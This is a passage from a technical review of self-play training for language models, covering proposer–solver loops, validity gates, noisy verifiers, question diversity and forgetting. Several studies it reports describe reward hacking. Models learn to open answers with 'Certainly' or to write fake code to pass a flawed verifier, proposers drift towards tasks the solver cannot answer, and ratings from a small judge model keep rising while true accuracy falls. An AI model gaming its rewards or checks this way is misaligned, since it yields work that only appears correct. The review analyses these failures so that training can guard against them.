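| 3 | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| 4 | – | 42.2% |

The two sets of figures differ by 8 to 14 points, so the true level is uncertain, but both show a steep fall. Some fall is likely under this design because the proposer keeps searching for questions on which the solver's answers disagree, and the vote becomes less reliable as the questions get harder. R-Zero's benchmark scores eventually decline too, though Huang and colleagues found no single level of label accuracy at which the decline began.

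*SynCo* (2026) checks tasks more strictly. It passes a problem to the solver only if the problem is well posed, the proposer's solution agrees with its stated answer, and enough independent solutions support that answer. The proposer receives a reward of −0.5 for each rejected problem. A wrong answer could still pass if the independent solutions share a mistake.

### Training with and without a gate

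In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues varied the gate and the rewards separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, to write short Python programs and predict their output. With the gate on, a program entered the training pool only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, any proposal in a readable format could enter.

The solver received one of two rewards. The truth reward was 1 if its answer matched Python's output and 0 otherwise. The agreement reward was the share of its 16 attempts that gave the same answer, right or wrong. The proposer's reward was 1 − s, where s was the solve rate, measured against either Python's output or the output the proposer had predicted.

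They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language that the model had not seen before. The language has 15 operators, such as addition and "if–then–else", and two whole-number variables. Every valid expression evaluates to exactly one whole number. The table gives the final accuracy of all seven configurations on both tasks.

| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Gate | Python | Artificial language |
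|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Own prediction | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own prediction | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Own prediction | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

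With the gate on, Python accuracy rose to at least 0.67, even when neither reward used the true output. Without the gate, it fell below 0.01 under every combination of rewards. Models trained without the gate also lost their ability to write code and to infer a program's input from its output, while models trained with it improved at both.

Pu and colleagues report only one run per configuration, all with the same small model. The Python contrast is far too large and consistent to be chance, but smaller differences in the table could be.

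### How agreement replaces accuracy

Suppose ten of the solver's 16 attempts give the answer 4 and six give 5. Under the agreement reward, each 4 gets a reward of 0.625 and each 5 gets 0.375, whatever the program prints. Training makes 4 more common, which increases its reward the next time. Once all 16 attempts agree, they all get a reward of 1, so GRPO has no differences to learn from and the reward can't correct the answer if it is wrong.

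Reaching agreement this way is easiest on ambiguous tasks. If a program has a definite output, different attempts to work through the code tend to reach the same correct answer. But if a program prints a set of words in an unpredictable order, the solver can't work out the order from the code. It can still get the full reward by always following a habit, such as listing the words alphabetically, and a simple enough habit will work for many programs. Pu and colleagues found that once the solver had settled into a false consensus, flawed tasks earned higher rewards than sound ones.

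They tracked the problem by subtracting the solver's true accuracy from its agreement reward. In Python runs without a gate, this gap approached its maximum of 1 within about 200 steps, so the solver's attempts nearly always agreed and were nearly always wrong.

The runs with a truth reward failed in a different way. The proposer began writing programs whose output depended on random ordering, on how Python displays decimals, or on side effects. The "true" output was then the result of one particular run, which the solver could not predict. The proposer's reward, 1 − s, probably encouraged such programs, because it is highest for tasks that the solver always fails. Pu and colleagues did not test Absolute Zero's version, which gives zero reward for those tasks.

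When the solver learned from agreement and there was no gate, the Python run collapsed sooner if the proposer's reward used the true output than if it used the proposer's own prediction. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They suggest that the proposer rewarded using true outputs wrote cleaner, better-structured programs, which made it easier for the solver's attempts to converge on the same answer, right or wrong.

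That explanation does not fit well with their claim that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks. Another possibility is that a proposer rewarded according to the true output earns the most from programs that the solver gets wrong, and an agreement reward then strengthens whichever wrong answer is most common. The effect itself also needs confirmation, because it comes from comparing the speed of two single runs. In the artificial language, the run with the same proposer reward ended with the higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18.

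### What happens when the gate leaks

Pu and colleagues next tested an imperfect gate. Programs that passed the check always entered the pool, and those that failed entered with a fixed probability, the leak rate. The researchers tried seven leak rates from 0 to 100 percent, with the solver learning from agreement and the proposer's reward based on its own predictions.

At a leak rate of 5 percent, the gap between agreement and true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy at predicting outputs on separate test programs fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was 0.651 at a leak rate of 20 percent and 0.004 at 40 percent.

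The collapse did not show in a mixed score that averaged this test with easier and less closely related ones. At a leak rate of 40 percent, the mixed score was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, even though the model had almost entirely lost the skill it was practising. A developer who looked only at this score would have concluded that training had achieved little. The mixed score fell below its starting value only at a leak rate of 70 percent.

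Developers should therefore check a sample of training answers against the true answers, even if the reward doesn't use them, and report results on the trained skill separately from any average. A widening gap between the training answers and the true ones is an early warning, but it doesn't reliably predict collapse, since test accuracy held up at leak rates of up to 20 percent. Where no program can supply the true answers, people or another model must label the sample.

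The share of bad tasks in the pool depends on the proposer as well as the leak rate, so it can rise even when the leak rate stays constant. If half of 100 proposals are bad, a 5 percent leak rate admits two or three bad tasks alongside 50 good ones. If the proposer drifts until 90 are bad, the same leak rate admits four or five alongside only ten good ones, and bad tasks make up almost a third of the new material.

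In a further run, Pu and colleagues kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then introduced a 5 percent leak, to see whether a stabilised model could tolerate it. At step 500, its accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 under a strict gate. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier run, where the same leak did almost no harm when present from the start. Either a late leak is worse than an early one, or results vary a lot between runs. Repeated runs are needed to tell which.

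### Does the gate matter more than the reward?

Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate, not the reward, determines whether self-play remains stable. Their results from the artificial language limit that conclusion, because whether the model collapsed without a gate depended on the solver's reward. The two ungated runs with a truth reward ended at 0.50 and 0.58, close to the starting accuracy of 0.53, while the two with an agreement reward fell well below it.

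They reply that the language acts as an implicit gate, because none of its expressions has an ambiguous value. This is reasonable, but it changes the claim. The claim is now that a truth reward needs tasks with definite answers, and an explicit gate is only one way to get them. The runs that survived without an explicit gate also showed no clear evidence of learning. The test had 150 questions, so each score has a standard error of about four points, and even the 7 to 10 point gains with the gate on are uncertain.

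*Propose, Solve, Verify* gives stronger evidence that checking answers matters. In its loop, the proposer writes specifications, and the solver makes ten attempts at each, writing both a program and the proof steps that Verus needs. Training then fine-tunes the original model on at most one verified solution per specification. The proposer's weights stay fixed, but its prompt includes earlier specifications labelled by how often the current solver succeeds at them, and asks for new ones at a chosen difficulty.

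Wilf and colleagues ran the system five times with a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded. The loop started from the specifications in Dafny2Verus, so only the other two columns show results on unfamiliar problems.

| Training method | Dafny2Verus | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified solutions to the starting problems only | 34.5% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
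| Full self-play | 65.6% | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| Self-play without checking solutions | 31.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% |

Without the check on solutions, self-play lost its whole advantage. Removing the check on new specifications wasted computation but did not reduce performance. An invalid specification has no valid solution, so a sound verifier rejects every attempt to solve it and nothing from it enters the training data.

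Even without checking solutions, the system did not collapse as the Python runs had. One likely reason is that each round restarted from the original model, so errors in the weights could not build up. Another is that no reward trained the proposer to propose tasks that confused the solver.

The harm a wrong answer does also depends on how the model learns from it. In *On-Policy Self-Training*, Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, write questions on given topics, each with an answer and an explanation. A "student" copy saw only the question and answered it. A "teacher", whose weights were a running average of the student's, also saw the generated answer and explanation. At each point in the student's response, training moved its probabilities for the next word towards the teacher's. A wrong generated answer could mislead the teacher, but the student was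 not trained to copy it directly.

On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, this raised accuracy from 37.5 to 42.7 percent with no filtering. Requiring the model to reach the same answer again, both in a fresh context and after rewording the question, raised it to 45.4 percent. Dropping questions that the student already answered consistently brought it to 47.7 percent, so filtering accounted for about half the total gain.

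Sick and colleagues then turned off the filters and replaced three-quarters of the answers with wrong ones. Accuracy fell by only 1.9 points and remained above its starting level. A model trained to imitate the answers lost 5.7 points and ended below its starting level. The filters measure consistency, so they would still admit a mistake that the model always makes. The model also earned no reward for writing questions, so training did not push it towards ambiguous tasks, a pressure that a gate would otherwise have to withstand.

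### Noisy verifiers on fixed tasks

When the tasks are fixed, training can tolerate many random errors in the reward. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 374 programming problems. With probability p, they reversed every test result for a group of attempts at the same problem. The average final score stayed within one point of the score from error-free training for p up to 20 percent, and within about two points at 30 percent. It dropped substantially at 40 percent and above.

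The mathematics of GRPO helps explain this. Reversing every result in a group changes the sign of each advantage A, so on average the model receives

(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A

At p = 0.2, the average signal is 60 percent as strong but still points in the right direction. Errors that affected individual attempts were more harmful. At a rate of 10 percent, they lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, though this was tested in only two runs.

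Real verifiers also make systematic errors, which a model can learn to exploit. The best score was 0.871 when a 30-billion-parameter model replaced the unit tests as the judge, and 0.704 when a four-billion-parameter model did. With the smaller judge, the score then fell while the judge's ratings kept rising. Plesner and colleagues say their results do not show that training can withstand persistent bias.

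In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of systematic verifier errors by training two small models to add and subtract decimals with a verifier that also accepted any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to begin their responses with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but stopped improving too early. When it was "python", they learned to write imitation code with an invented output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

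The verifier's initial error rate did not predict how training turned out. A verifier that accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low caused a plateau. One that accepted errors in only one direction made fewer mistakes at first but led to worse results. Rejecting correct answers was less harmful than accepting wrong ones. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and still improved.

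Egashira and colleagues also tried using a perfect verifier for some of the training steps. Using it for one step in ten largely prevented the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it for half the steps. Occasional checks against the truth may therefore be enough for mild errors but not for severe ones.

The errors in a proposer–solver loop resemble those in Egashira and colleagues' work more than random noise, because the rewards can lead the proposer towards tasks on which the check fails. Pu and colleagues cite a theorem by Rad and colleagues that learning can succeed despite random errors as long as the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. By the equivalent measure, Pu and colleagues' gate should have worked at any leak rate below 100 percent, so they attribute the earlier collapse to feedback within self-play. But the theorem concerns errors in rewarding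 answers, whereas the leak affected which tasks entered training. The solver in that experiment also learned from agreement throughout, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback.

### The shrinking supply of usable tasks

A strict gate kept training stable, but the model eventually stopped improving. Late in Pu and colleagues' Python runs, only about 0.7 percent of proposals entered the training pool, or roughly one new task from the 128 proposals the model wrote at each step. In the run with truth rewards for both roles, accuracy rose quickly for the first 160 steps, while new tasks were plentiful. It rose more slowly until about step 440, as the solver practised on stored tasks, and then stopped rising.

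Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage of usable proposals mainly to a separate requirement that tasks match the solver's level, which fewer proposals met as the solver improved. Loosening the validity check did not help. The share of usable proposals stayed flat at leak rates of up to 20 percent and rose only once the solver had collapsed. They suggest occasionally adding outside tasks, but did not test this.

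*Propose, Solve, Verify* wasted fewer proposals. About 45 percent of its specifications were new, and 48 percent of those were valid, so roughly one in five was both. Any specification with a verified solution could contribute to training, regardless of difficulty. Generating 32,000 specifications per round instead of 4,000 raised the success rate on Dafny2Verus from 59.5 to 74.3 percent. However, when the loop started from Dafny2Verus, the same increase left single-attempt success on HumanEval unchanged at about 14 percent.

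## Repeated questions and lost skills over successive rounds

A solver learns little from a valid question with a correct answer if it has already practised many like it. R-Zero penalises its proposer for repetition, but *R-Diverse* reports that the penalty fell over successive rounds while the questions became more similar. R-Zero's mathematics scores peaked after about three rounds and then dropped.

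### How repetition escapes R-Zero's penalty

R-Zero groups similar questions in each batch using BLEU, a score for how many words and short phrases two texts share. It then subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward for every question in that group. In a batch of 100, a question in a group of 20 loses 0.20, while a question alone in its group loses 0.01.

The comparison covers only the current batch, so reusing a question from an earlier round costs the proposer nothing. BLEU also compares wording, which can differ when the mathematics is the same. Here are two invented problems:

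- A farm has chickens and rabbits with 30 heads and 86 legs in all. How many rabbits are there?
- Motorcycles and cars fill a garage. Someone counts 20 vehicles on 56 wheels. Find the number of cars.

The problems have no pair of neighbouring words in common, so BLEU puts them in different groups. Yet one short program solves both. It takes the number of heads or vehicles, n, and the number of legs or wheels, m, and solves x + y = n and 2x + 4y = m for y:

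y = (m − 2n) ÷ 2

The answers are 13 rabbits and 8 cars. If the proposer wrote 20 differently worded versions of this puzzle in a batch of 100, each would lose 0.01 instead of 0.20.

The same thing happens in real runs. *R-Diverse* lists three versions, from different rounds, of a question about arranging the letters of "MATHEMATICS" with no two vowels adjacent. In R-Zero's fifth round, Li and colleagues found that BLEU-based clustering had split the most common type of question into 22 groups.

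R-Diverse measured recycling across rounds by asking GPT-4o whether each new question duplicated any of the three most similar earlier ones. The share of duplicates in R-Zero rose from 71 to 84 percent. Both figures are probably too high, because R-Diverse instructed GPT-4o to count two questions as duplicates if they used the same technique, and to choose "duplicate" when in doubt. Some of the rise would occur even if the proposer never changed, because the stock of earlier questions grows every round and a close match becomes easier to find.

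Li and colleagues measured repetition within single rounds, which a growing stock of questions can't explain. They had GPT-5.6-Sol sort 200 questions from each round by their underlying task. The five most common types made up 17 percent of R-Zero's first-round sample and 69 percent of its fifth.

### Comparing questions by their solutions

R-Diverse keeps R-Zero's loop but changes how repetition is measured. A code-writing model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, translates each question into a short Python function that would solve it. The function takes the question's numbers as inputs and uses neutral variable names, so rabbits and cars both become y. A second model converts the function into a vector, and R-Diverse compares questions by the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

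The system compares each question with the rest of its batch and with a memory of questions from all earlier rounds. The memory holds only questions that passed the difficulty filter. The penalty for resembling them is

0.5 × max(0, highest similarity − 0.5) + 0.5 × max(0, average similarity − 0.25)

The first term discourages copying any one earlier question. The second discourages questions from a heavily used area, even if they don't closely copy any earlier question.

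Suppose a new rabbit puzzle has a similarity of 0.9 to its nearest match and an average similarity of 0.45 to the memory. The penalty is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Even if the solver's answers split evenly, which earns the highest difficulty reward of 0.5, the puzzle's total reward is only 0.2 before the batch penalty. A question below both similarity thresholds earns 0.3 if 70 percent of the solver's answers are the same, so the proposer gets a higher reward for a new question, even though its difficulty is less ideal.

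R-Diverse also replays old questions to the solver. In each round, 30 percent of the solver's training questions come from the memory, with their original pseudo-labels.

The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks for the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| | Before training | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 |
| R-Diverse | 42.6 | 50.7 | 52.6 |

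The paper's main comparison is between R-Diverse's score of 52.59 after five rounds and R-Zero's 49.07 after three. After three rounds each, R-Diverse led by only 1.6 points, but by the fifth round R-Zero had lost nearly all its gains and the lead had grown to almost ten points. With the eight-billion-parameter model, R-Zero declined less, from 54.7 to 53.1, while R-Diverse reached 56.5.

R-Diverse's developers also removed its parts one at a time from the five-round system.

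| Version of R-Diverse | Mathematics average | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.59 | – |
| No memory penalty and no replay | 49.62 | −2.97 |
| Replay kept, no memory penalty | 49.88 | −2.71 |
| No penalty for highest similarity | 50.60 | −1.99 |
| No penalty for average similarity | 50.64 | −1.95 |
| No replay | 51.18 | −1.41 |
| No comparison by solution program | 50.50 | −2.09 |
| No translation into programs | 50.79 | −1.80 |
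| No vectors for comparing programs | 51.05 | −1.54 |

Every part appears to help, and the memory penalty helps most. But the paper gives one score per version with no error bars, so the order of the smaller effects may be due to chance.

Li and colleagues re-ran both methods while testing their own system, R-Quest, and found a much smaller advantage for R-Diverse. From a starting score of 46.2, R-Zero rose to 49.1 and R-Diverse to 49.8. These are each method's best scores over five rounds, so they don't show whether R-Diverse keeps improving when R-Zero declines, which is the more important claim. Li and colleagues may also have tuned R-Diverse, a rival method, less carefully than their own.

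R-Quest controls repetition more simply. A frozen copy of the starting model compares each new question with eight others from the same batch, and the question earns no difficulty reward if it matches any of them in type. A question passes this check about 43 percent of the time (0.9^8) if a tenth of the batch shares its type, but only 6 percent of the time if 30 percent does.

This check has no memory of earlier rounds, yet it limited the five largest question types to 24 percent of the fifth-round sample, compared with 69 percent for R-Zero. Judging repetition by wording may explain more of R-Zero's narrowing than the lack of a memory does, although R-Diverse's ablations suggest that the memory matters slightly more. When Li and colleagues doubled the number of comparisons to 16, the questions became more varied but the mathematics scores fell. They suggest that the stricter check excluded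 harder versions of familiar problems, which a solver may need.

### Other ways to define a new question

A question can be new to the proposer but familiar to the solver. *OCNR* (2026) therefore measures novelty using the solver's internal representations. A detector trained on past training problems flags new ones that the solver represents similarly, and the proposer loses reward for them. This method does not need a separate code-writing model. In Li and colleagues' comparison, OCNR scored 49.6, between R-Zero and R-Diverse.

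Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, instead rewards a proposer for covering neglected areas of mathematics. The method, Prism, divides about 12,500 existing competition problems into 128 clusters by similarity of meaning. It assigns each new question to the nearest cluster and keeps a running count of visits, which carries over between rounds. The proposer's reward is

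difficulty score × (1 + 5e^(−v))

where v is the cluster's count divided by the average count. The difficulty score is 1 when the solver's answers agree 75 percent of the time, and 0 when agreement is below 50 or above 90 percent. At the ideal difficulty, a question earns 6 in an unvisited cluster, about 2.8 in one with an average count, and 1.1 in one with four times the average. Because the formula multiplies the two parts, a question with a difficulty score of zero earns nothing, however rare its topic.

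The untrained model's questions fell into 89 of the clusters. R-Zero's fell into 65, with 951 questions in a single cluster, mostly about when one polynomial divides another. Prism's fell into 107. The higher count shows that the reward changed the questions as intended, but it isn't an independent measure of variety, because Mishra used the same clusters to reward the proposer and to evaluate it.

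Prism beat R-Zero on all seven mathematics benchmarks, with gains of 1.4 points on MATH-500 and 4.0 on AMC. Mishra reports re-running R-Zero for this comparison, but five of the seven R-Zero scores are identical to those in *R-Diverse*, so some of them may come from earlier published results. In the ablation, which used only MATH-500, the coverage reward alone added 0.9 points. That could easily be chance, because with 500 problems each score has a standard error of almost two points.

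*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) restricts the proposer's choice of words, whereas the other remedies change its reward. For each batch, the method blocks a random 15 or 25 percent of the tokens (words and parts of words) that the proposer can write, apart from those needed for formatting. With 25 percent blocked, a template that depends on ten particular tokens is fully available in only about 6 percent of batches (0.75^10). The blocked set keeps changing, so the proposer can't keep using one substitute wording either.

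Dineen and colleagues found that nearly all of the narrowing in ordinary R-Zero happened between the first and second rounds. With the 4B model, the solver's average agreement on new questions rose from 0.50 to 0.86, well above the 0.7 limit for using a question in training. The estimated number of distinct question types stopped growing just as early, while a BLEU-based measure of variety barely changed. A remedy introduced after the first round may therefore come too late.

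The benefit depended on the size of the model. These are average scores on six mathematics benchmarks after five rounds, each from three runs.

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| R-Zero | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| 15 percent of tokens blocked | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| 25 percent of tokens blocked | 36.5 | 43.8 |

Dineen and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller model's limited ability to work around missing words. To test the questions separately from the loop, they took the fifth-round questions from the 8B runs and kept only those whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed. They then trained one new 4B model on the questions written with blocked tokens, which scored 41.3, and another on R-Zero's questions, which scored 38.2. Better questions therefore seem to explain part of the gain, although blocking tokens also produced more questions with confirmed answers,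 which may have helped.

Varied questions can still be uninformative. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, propose measuring how much structure a model can extract from its training data. They train a model on the data and add up, over all tokens:

error when the model first meets the token − error after training

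Random digits add almost nothing to the total, because the model predicts them badly both before and after training. A familiar puzzle also adds little, because the model already predicts it well. The total is highest for unfamiliar data with patterns the model can learn.

In a small experiment modelled on Absolute Zero, this quantity fluctuated over successive rounds instead of rising steadily. Liu and colleagues regard this as a central reason why self-play stalls. They acknowledge that the measure is new and not widely validated, and that some learnable structure may not help with the task. The result also depends on which model does the learning, as the measured information first rose and then fell when they used larger solvers.

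### Recycling without a rock-paper-scissors cycle

*R-Diverse* calls the return of old questions "mode cycling". The name fits loosely, since the curriculum revisits earlier tasks, but in a game such as rock-paper-scissors, a player returns to an old move because the opponent's latest change has made it effective again.

A proposer–solver loop could cycle if the solver forgot old skills. Suppose the solver answers geometry questions correctly half the time, which earns R-Zero's proposer a difficulty reward of 0.5. The solver practises until it succeeds 90 percent of the time, the reward drops to 0.1, and the proposer switches to algebra. While the solver practises algebra, its accuracy on geometry falls back to 50 percent. Geometry questions then earn 0.5 again, so the proposer returns to them. Both models respond correctly to their rewards at every step, but neither makes lasting progress.

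A narrow proposer can repeat itself without any such cycle. Once it finds a few templates that earn reward, training leads it to use them more and more. They keep earning reward as long as the solver doesn't master them, perhaps because each new set of numbers makes the problem hard again, or because the majority vote supplies wrong answers.

Three measurements would help to tell these explanations apart.

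| Measurement | Narrow proposer | Cycle driven by forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each question type, round by round | Favourite types grow and stay common | Types disappear and later return |
| Later solvers' accuracy on earlier questions | Need not fall | Falls, then recovers when the type returns |
| Effect of replaying old questions to the solver | Proposer keeps its favourites | Proposer has less reason to return to old types |

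The evidence so far fits a proposer with a narrow range of questions better than one that cycles. The five largest question types in R-Zero made up a sharply rising share of questions over five rounds, and questions became increasingly similar to those from earlier rounds. Dineen and colleagues' measures changed early and then levelled off, with no sign of topics rotating. This recycling should therefore not count as cycling in the game-theoretic sense unless new data show otherwise. None of these studies followed individual question types from round to round, so a slower rotation among the most common types remains possible.

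### Has the solver forgotten anything?

A curriculum can repeat itself without making the solver forget. Testing for forgetting requires giving later solvers questions that earlier solvers could answer. R-Diverse did this with a set of 200 questions from each round, using GPT-4o's answers as the reference. The table shows the percentage of questions each solver answered correctly in each of the first three sets.

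| Questions from | Before training | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 | Solver 4 | Solver 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 47.5 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 | 58.0 | 60.5 |
| Round 2 | 44.0 | 50.5 | 54.0 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 55.0 |
| Round 3 | 46.5 | 47.5 | 49.5 | 51.5 | 53.0 | 56.5 |

The solvers mostly got better at old questions. The few declines are 1.5 points or less, well within the standard error of about 3.5 points. This is direct evidence against substantial forgetting in R-Diverse, but the solver replayed old questions throughout, so the result is only weak evidence about loops without replay.

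Removing replay lowered R-Diverse's benchmark average by 1.4 points, which the paper interprets as a sign of forgetting. But the accuracy of R-Zero's pseudo-labels falls with each round, and if the same is true of R-Diverse, replay could also help by supplying older questions with more reliable answers. Repeating the test above without replay would show whether the solver loses old skills.

Average accuracy can also hide losses. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, trained a 4B Qwen3 model on medical questions and tested it on four unrelated tasks. Average accuracy rose by 0.05 points, but 3.56 percent of the answers had gone from right to wrong and 3.61 percent from wrong to right. The researchers recommend reporting retention, the share of initially correct answers that remain correct. R-Diverse's table would be more informative with this figure, because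 the average could rise even if the model lost many correct answers.

R-Zero clearly loses skills in longer runs. After ten rounds in Li and colleagues' experiment, it scored well below where it started. This was probably due more to training on wrong answers than to lack of practice. By the tenth round, only 2 percent of the solver's majority answers to valid questions were correct, compared with 55 percent for R-Quest. Training on these answers made the solver's next set of labels worse.

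Li and colleagues' ablations also suggest that repetition did less damage than invalid questions. When they removed R-Quest's repetition check, scores declined slightly in later rounds but stayed above the starting level. Training eventually collapsed when they removed the validity check.

Forgetting through lack of practice is easier to see when researchers choose the order of the tasks. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026), two small models trained on their own correct answers in one medical field after another, and training on later fields overwrote skills from earlier ones. Penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for the earlier fields reduced this forgetting. The questions came from an existing dataset, so the experiment shows that self-training can cause forgetting, but not that a proposer would move from field to field in this way.

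Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, tested whether a model can avoid forgetting by training on examples it writes itself. They taught a tiny model four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, it completely lost the ability to do each earlier task. In another run, a frozen copy of the model generated examples of the earlier tasks before each new one, and mixing these into the training data eliminated the forgetting.

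Replay works only if the model has room for both old and new knowledge. Marek and colleagues trained a six-million-parameter model on English text until it was near capacity, and it could then learn Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model with spare capacity learned Spanish without this loss. They trained both with a KL penalty to keep the model's predictions on its own earlier text from changing. R-Zero's KL penalty applies to answers to the current questions, so it does less to protect skills that those questions don't use.

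Self-generated replay can also protect skills that it doesn't directly practise. When Cho and colleagues trained a model on a new task, C-STANCE, its accuracy on four held-out tasks fell by 4.3 points on average. When they added replay examples the model had written for four other tasks, held-out accuracy rose by 1.1 points and the model learned the new task equally well. With replay for only one task, held-out accuracy still fell by 4.0 points. A proposer that has narrowed to a few templates would therefore be a poor source of replay, even if every question it wrote was valid.

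These fine-tuning experiments used new tasks from outside the model, and a solver in a self-play loop may forget more slowly. Bailey and colleagues' theorem-proving system, Self-Guided Self-Play, kept a steady pass rate over a long run, which is some counter-evidence. Its design helps prevent forgetting because the solver keeps attempting every target theorem. If the solver begins to forget how to prove a theorem and its success rate on that theorem falls to one half or less, any proof it still finds goes back into training.

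## Tying the curriculum to the designers' target

Even when a proposer writes tasks that are valid, new and suitably difficult, training on them can lead the solver away from what the designers wanted. The tasks may exercise skills nobody needs. They may also present situations more or less often than they occur in real use, so the solver learns habits that work only in training. Developers try to prevent this with an anchor, which is outside material that ties the proposer to a chosen purpose.

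### When the curriculum changes the right answer

Suppose a scheduling assistant often gets requests containing "next Friday". In 80 percent of real requests the user means the coming Friday (A), in the rest the user means the Friday after that (B), and nothing else in the request shows which. A solver that always answers A is right 80 percent of the time. But a proposer rewarded for difficulty gets more reward for tasks in which B is correct, because the solver fails them, so it makes B the answer in 60 percent of its tasks. The solver then does best in training by always answering B, which raises its training accuracy from 40 to 60 percent but lowers its accuracy in real use from 80 to 20 percent.

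Every task in this example is valid, since some users do mean B. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this change in how often each situation occurs curriculum-induced covariate shift. They showed that, provided training still includes every situation found in real use, the shift changes the best policy only when it affects something the learner can't work out from what it has seen. If each request gave the date, practising mostly on B would do no harm. This makes fully stated mathematics problems fairly safe to practise on, unlike requests that leave the user's meaning unstated.

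Jiang and colleagues demonstrated the effect with an agent that crosses up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is correct in each level, and the agent can't see which. A correct apple earns 3 points and a correct banana earns 10. The apple is correct in 70 percent of levels, but always choosing the banana is still best, averaging 3.0 points against 2.1 for the apple. A curriculum that favoured levels where the agent had the most to gain kept switching the correct fruit, and the agent did worse than one trained on levels drawn at their true frequencies. The best results came from keeping each fruit correct at its true frequency and letting the curriculum choose only the rooms.

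This switching is a clear case of cycling in a curriculum, and the scheduling example could cycle the same way. Once the solver answers B, it fails the tasks in which A is correct, so the proposer earns more by returning to those tasks. If the proposer gains exactly what the solver loses, the game is matching pennies. At equilibrium, the solver answers A half the time, so it is right on only 50 percent of real requests.

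Fixing the frequencies gives the learner little practice with rare situations. In a second experiment, simulated cars drove on tracks with patches of invisible ice. Jiang and colleagues let the curriculum choose the tracks, but at each step a second simulator redrew the ice according to its true probability, given what the car had experienced so far. The car learned from the redrawn outcome.

| Training method | Average score, realistic ice | Average score, ice on 40% of the track |
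|---|---|---|
| Tracks drawn at true frequencies | 581 | 95 |
| Uncorrected curriculum | 543 | 43 |
| Curriculum with ice fixed at its true frequency | 618 | 75 |
| Curriculum with redrawn ice | 616 | 195 |

Jiang and colleagues introduced the problem with the example of a curriculum that has too much ice and produces an overcautious driver. In their experiment, the uncorrected curriculum had too little ice, probably because cars could score more on clear tracks and so had more to gain there. Designers may therefore not be able to predict from the reward alone which way a curriculum will shift.

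To make the correction, developers need a simulator that can return to any state, and they need to know the true frequencies. For a language model, someone would have to find out how often users mean A. Jiang writes in the thesis *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) that the benefits of curriculum learning come "at the cost of biased data". The anchors developers have built for language models mostly address the other problem, tasks that have little to do with the target.

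### Human examples and documents

The simplest way to anchor the proposer is to show it what people have written. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* describes R-Few, which puts zero to five human-approved questions in each proposer prompt. These come from a pool of about 2,300 or 11,600 questions, which is 1 or 5 percent of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions from the web. The proposer's reward is the same as R-Zero's. The paper also describes a reward term for similarity to the human questions, but its reward formula omits it, so the examples guide the proposer only through the prompt.

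| Average over nine benchmarks | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1 percent of WebInstruct | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5 percent of WebInstruct | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, all of WebInstruct | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The larger R-Few model beats General-Reasoner overall, but General-Reasoner is slightly ahead without AMC, a set of competition problems. R-Few's solver also trains directly on the human questions, weighting them more heavily, and no experiment separates the effect of this training from the effect of showing the questions to the proposer. The gain over R-Zero might therefore come partly from ordinary training on good data.

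The generated questions give better evidence that the human examples steer the curriculum. R-Zero's questions became much longer during training, while R-Few's stayed about the same length and remained varied. When the researchers drew the human examples from a single subject, the model usually improved most in that subject, although mathematics examples helped in many subjects.

Documents can supply answers as well as topics. In *SPICE*, built at Meta by Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), the proposer reads a passage from one of 20,000 documents and writes a question whose answer comes from that passage. The solver must answer without seeing the passage. Given a text about the solar system, an early proposer asked for the Moon's diameter, which the text states. A later one asked how far an alien planet must be from its star for its moon to produce perfect eclipses.

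A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 43.9 percent over eleven benchmarks with documents, compared with 40.7 percent without them. The choice of documents affected which skills improved.

| Documents | Mathematics average | General reasoning average |
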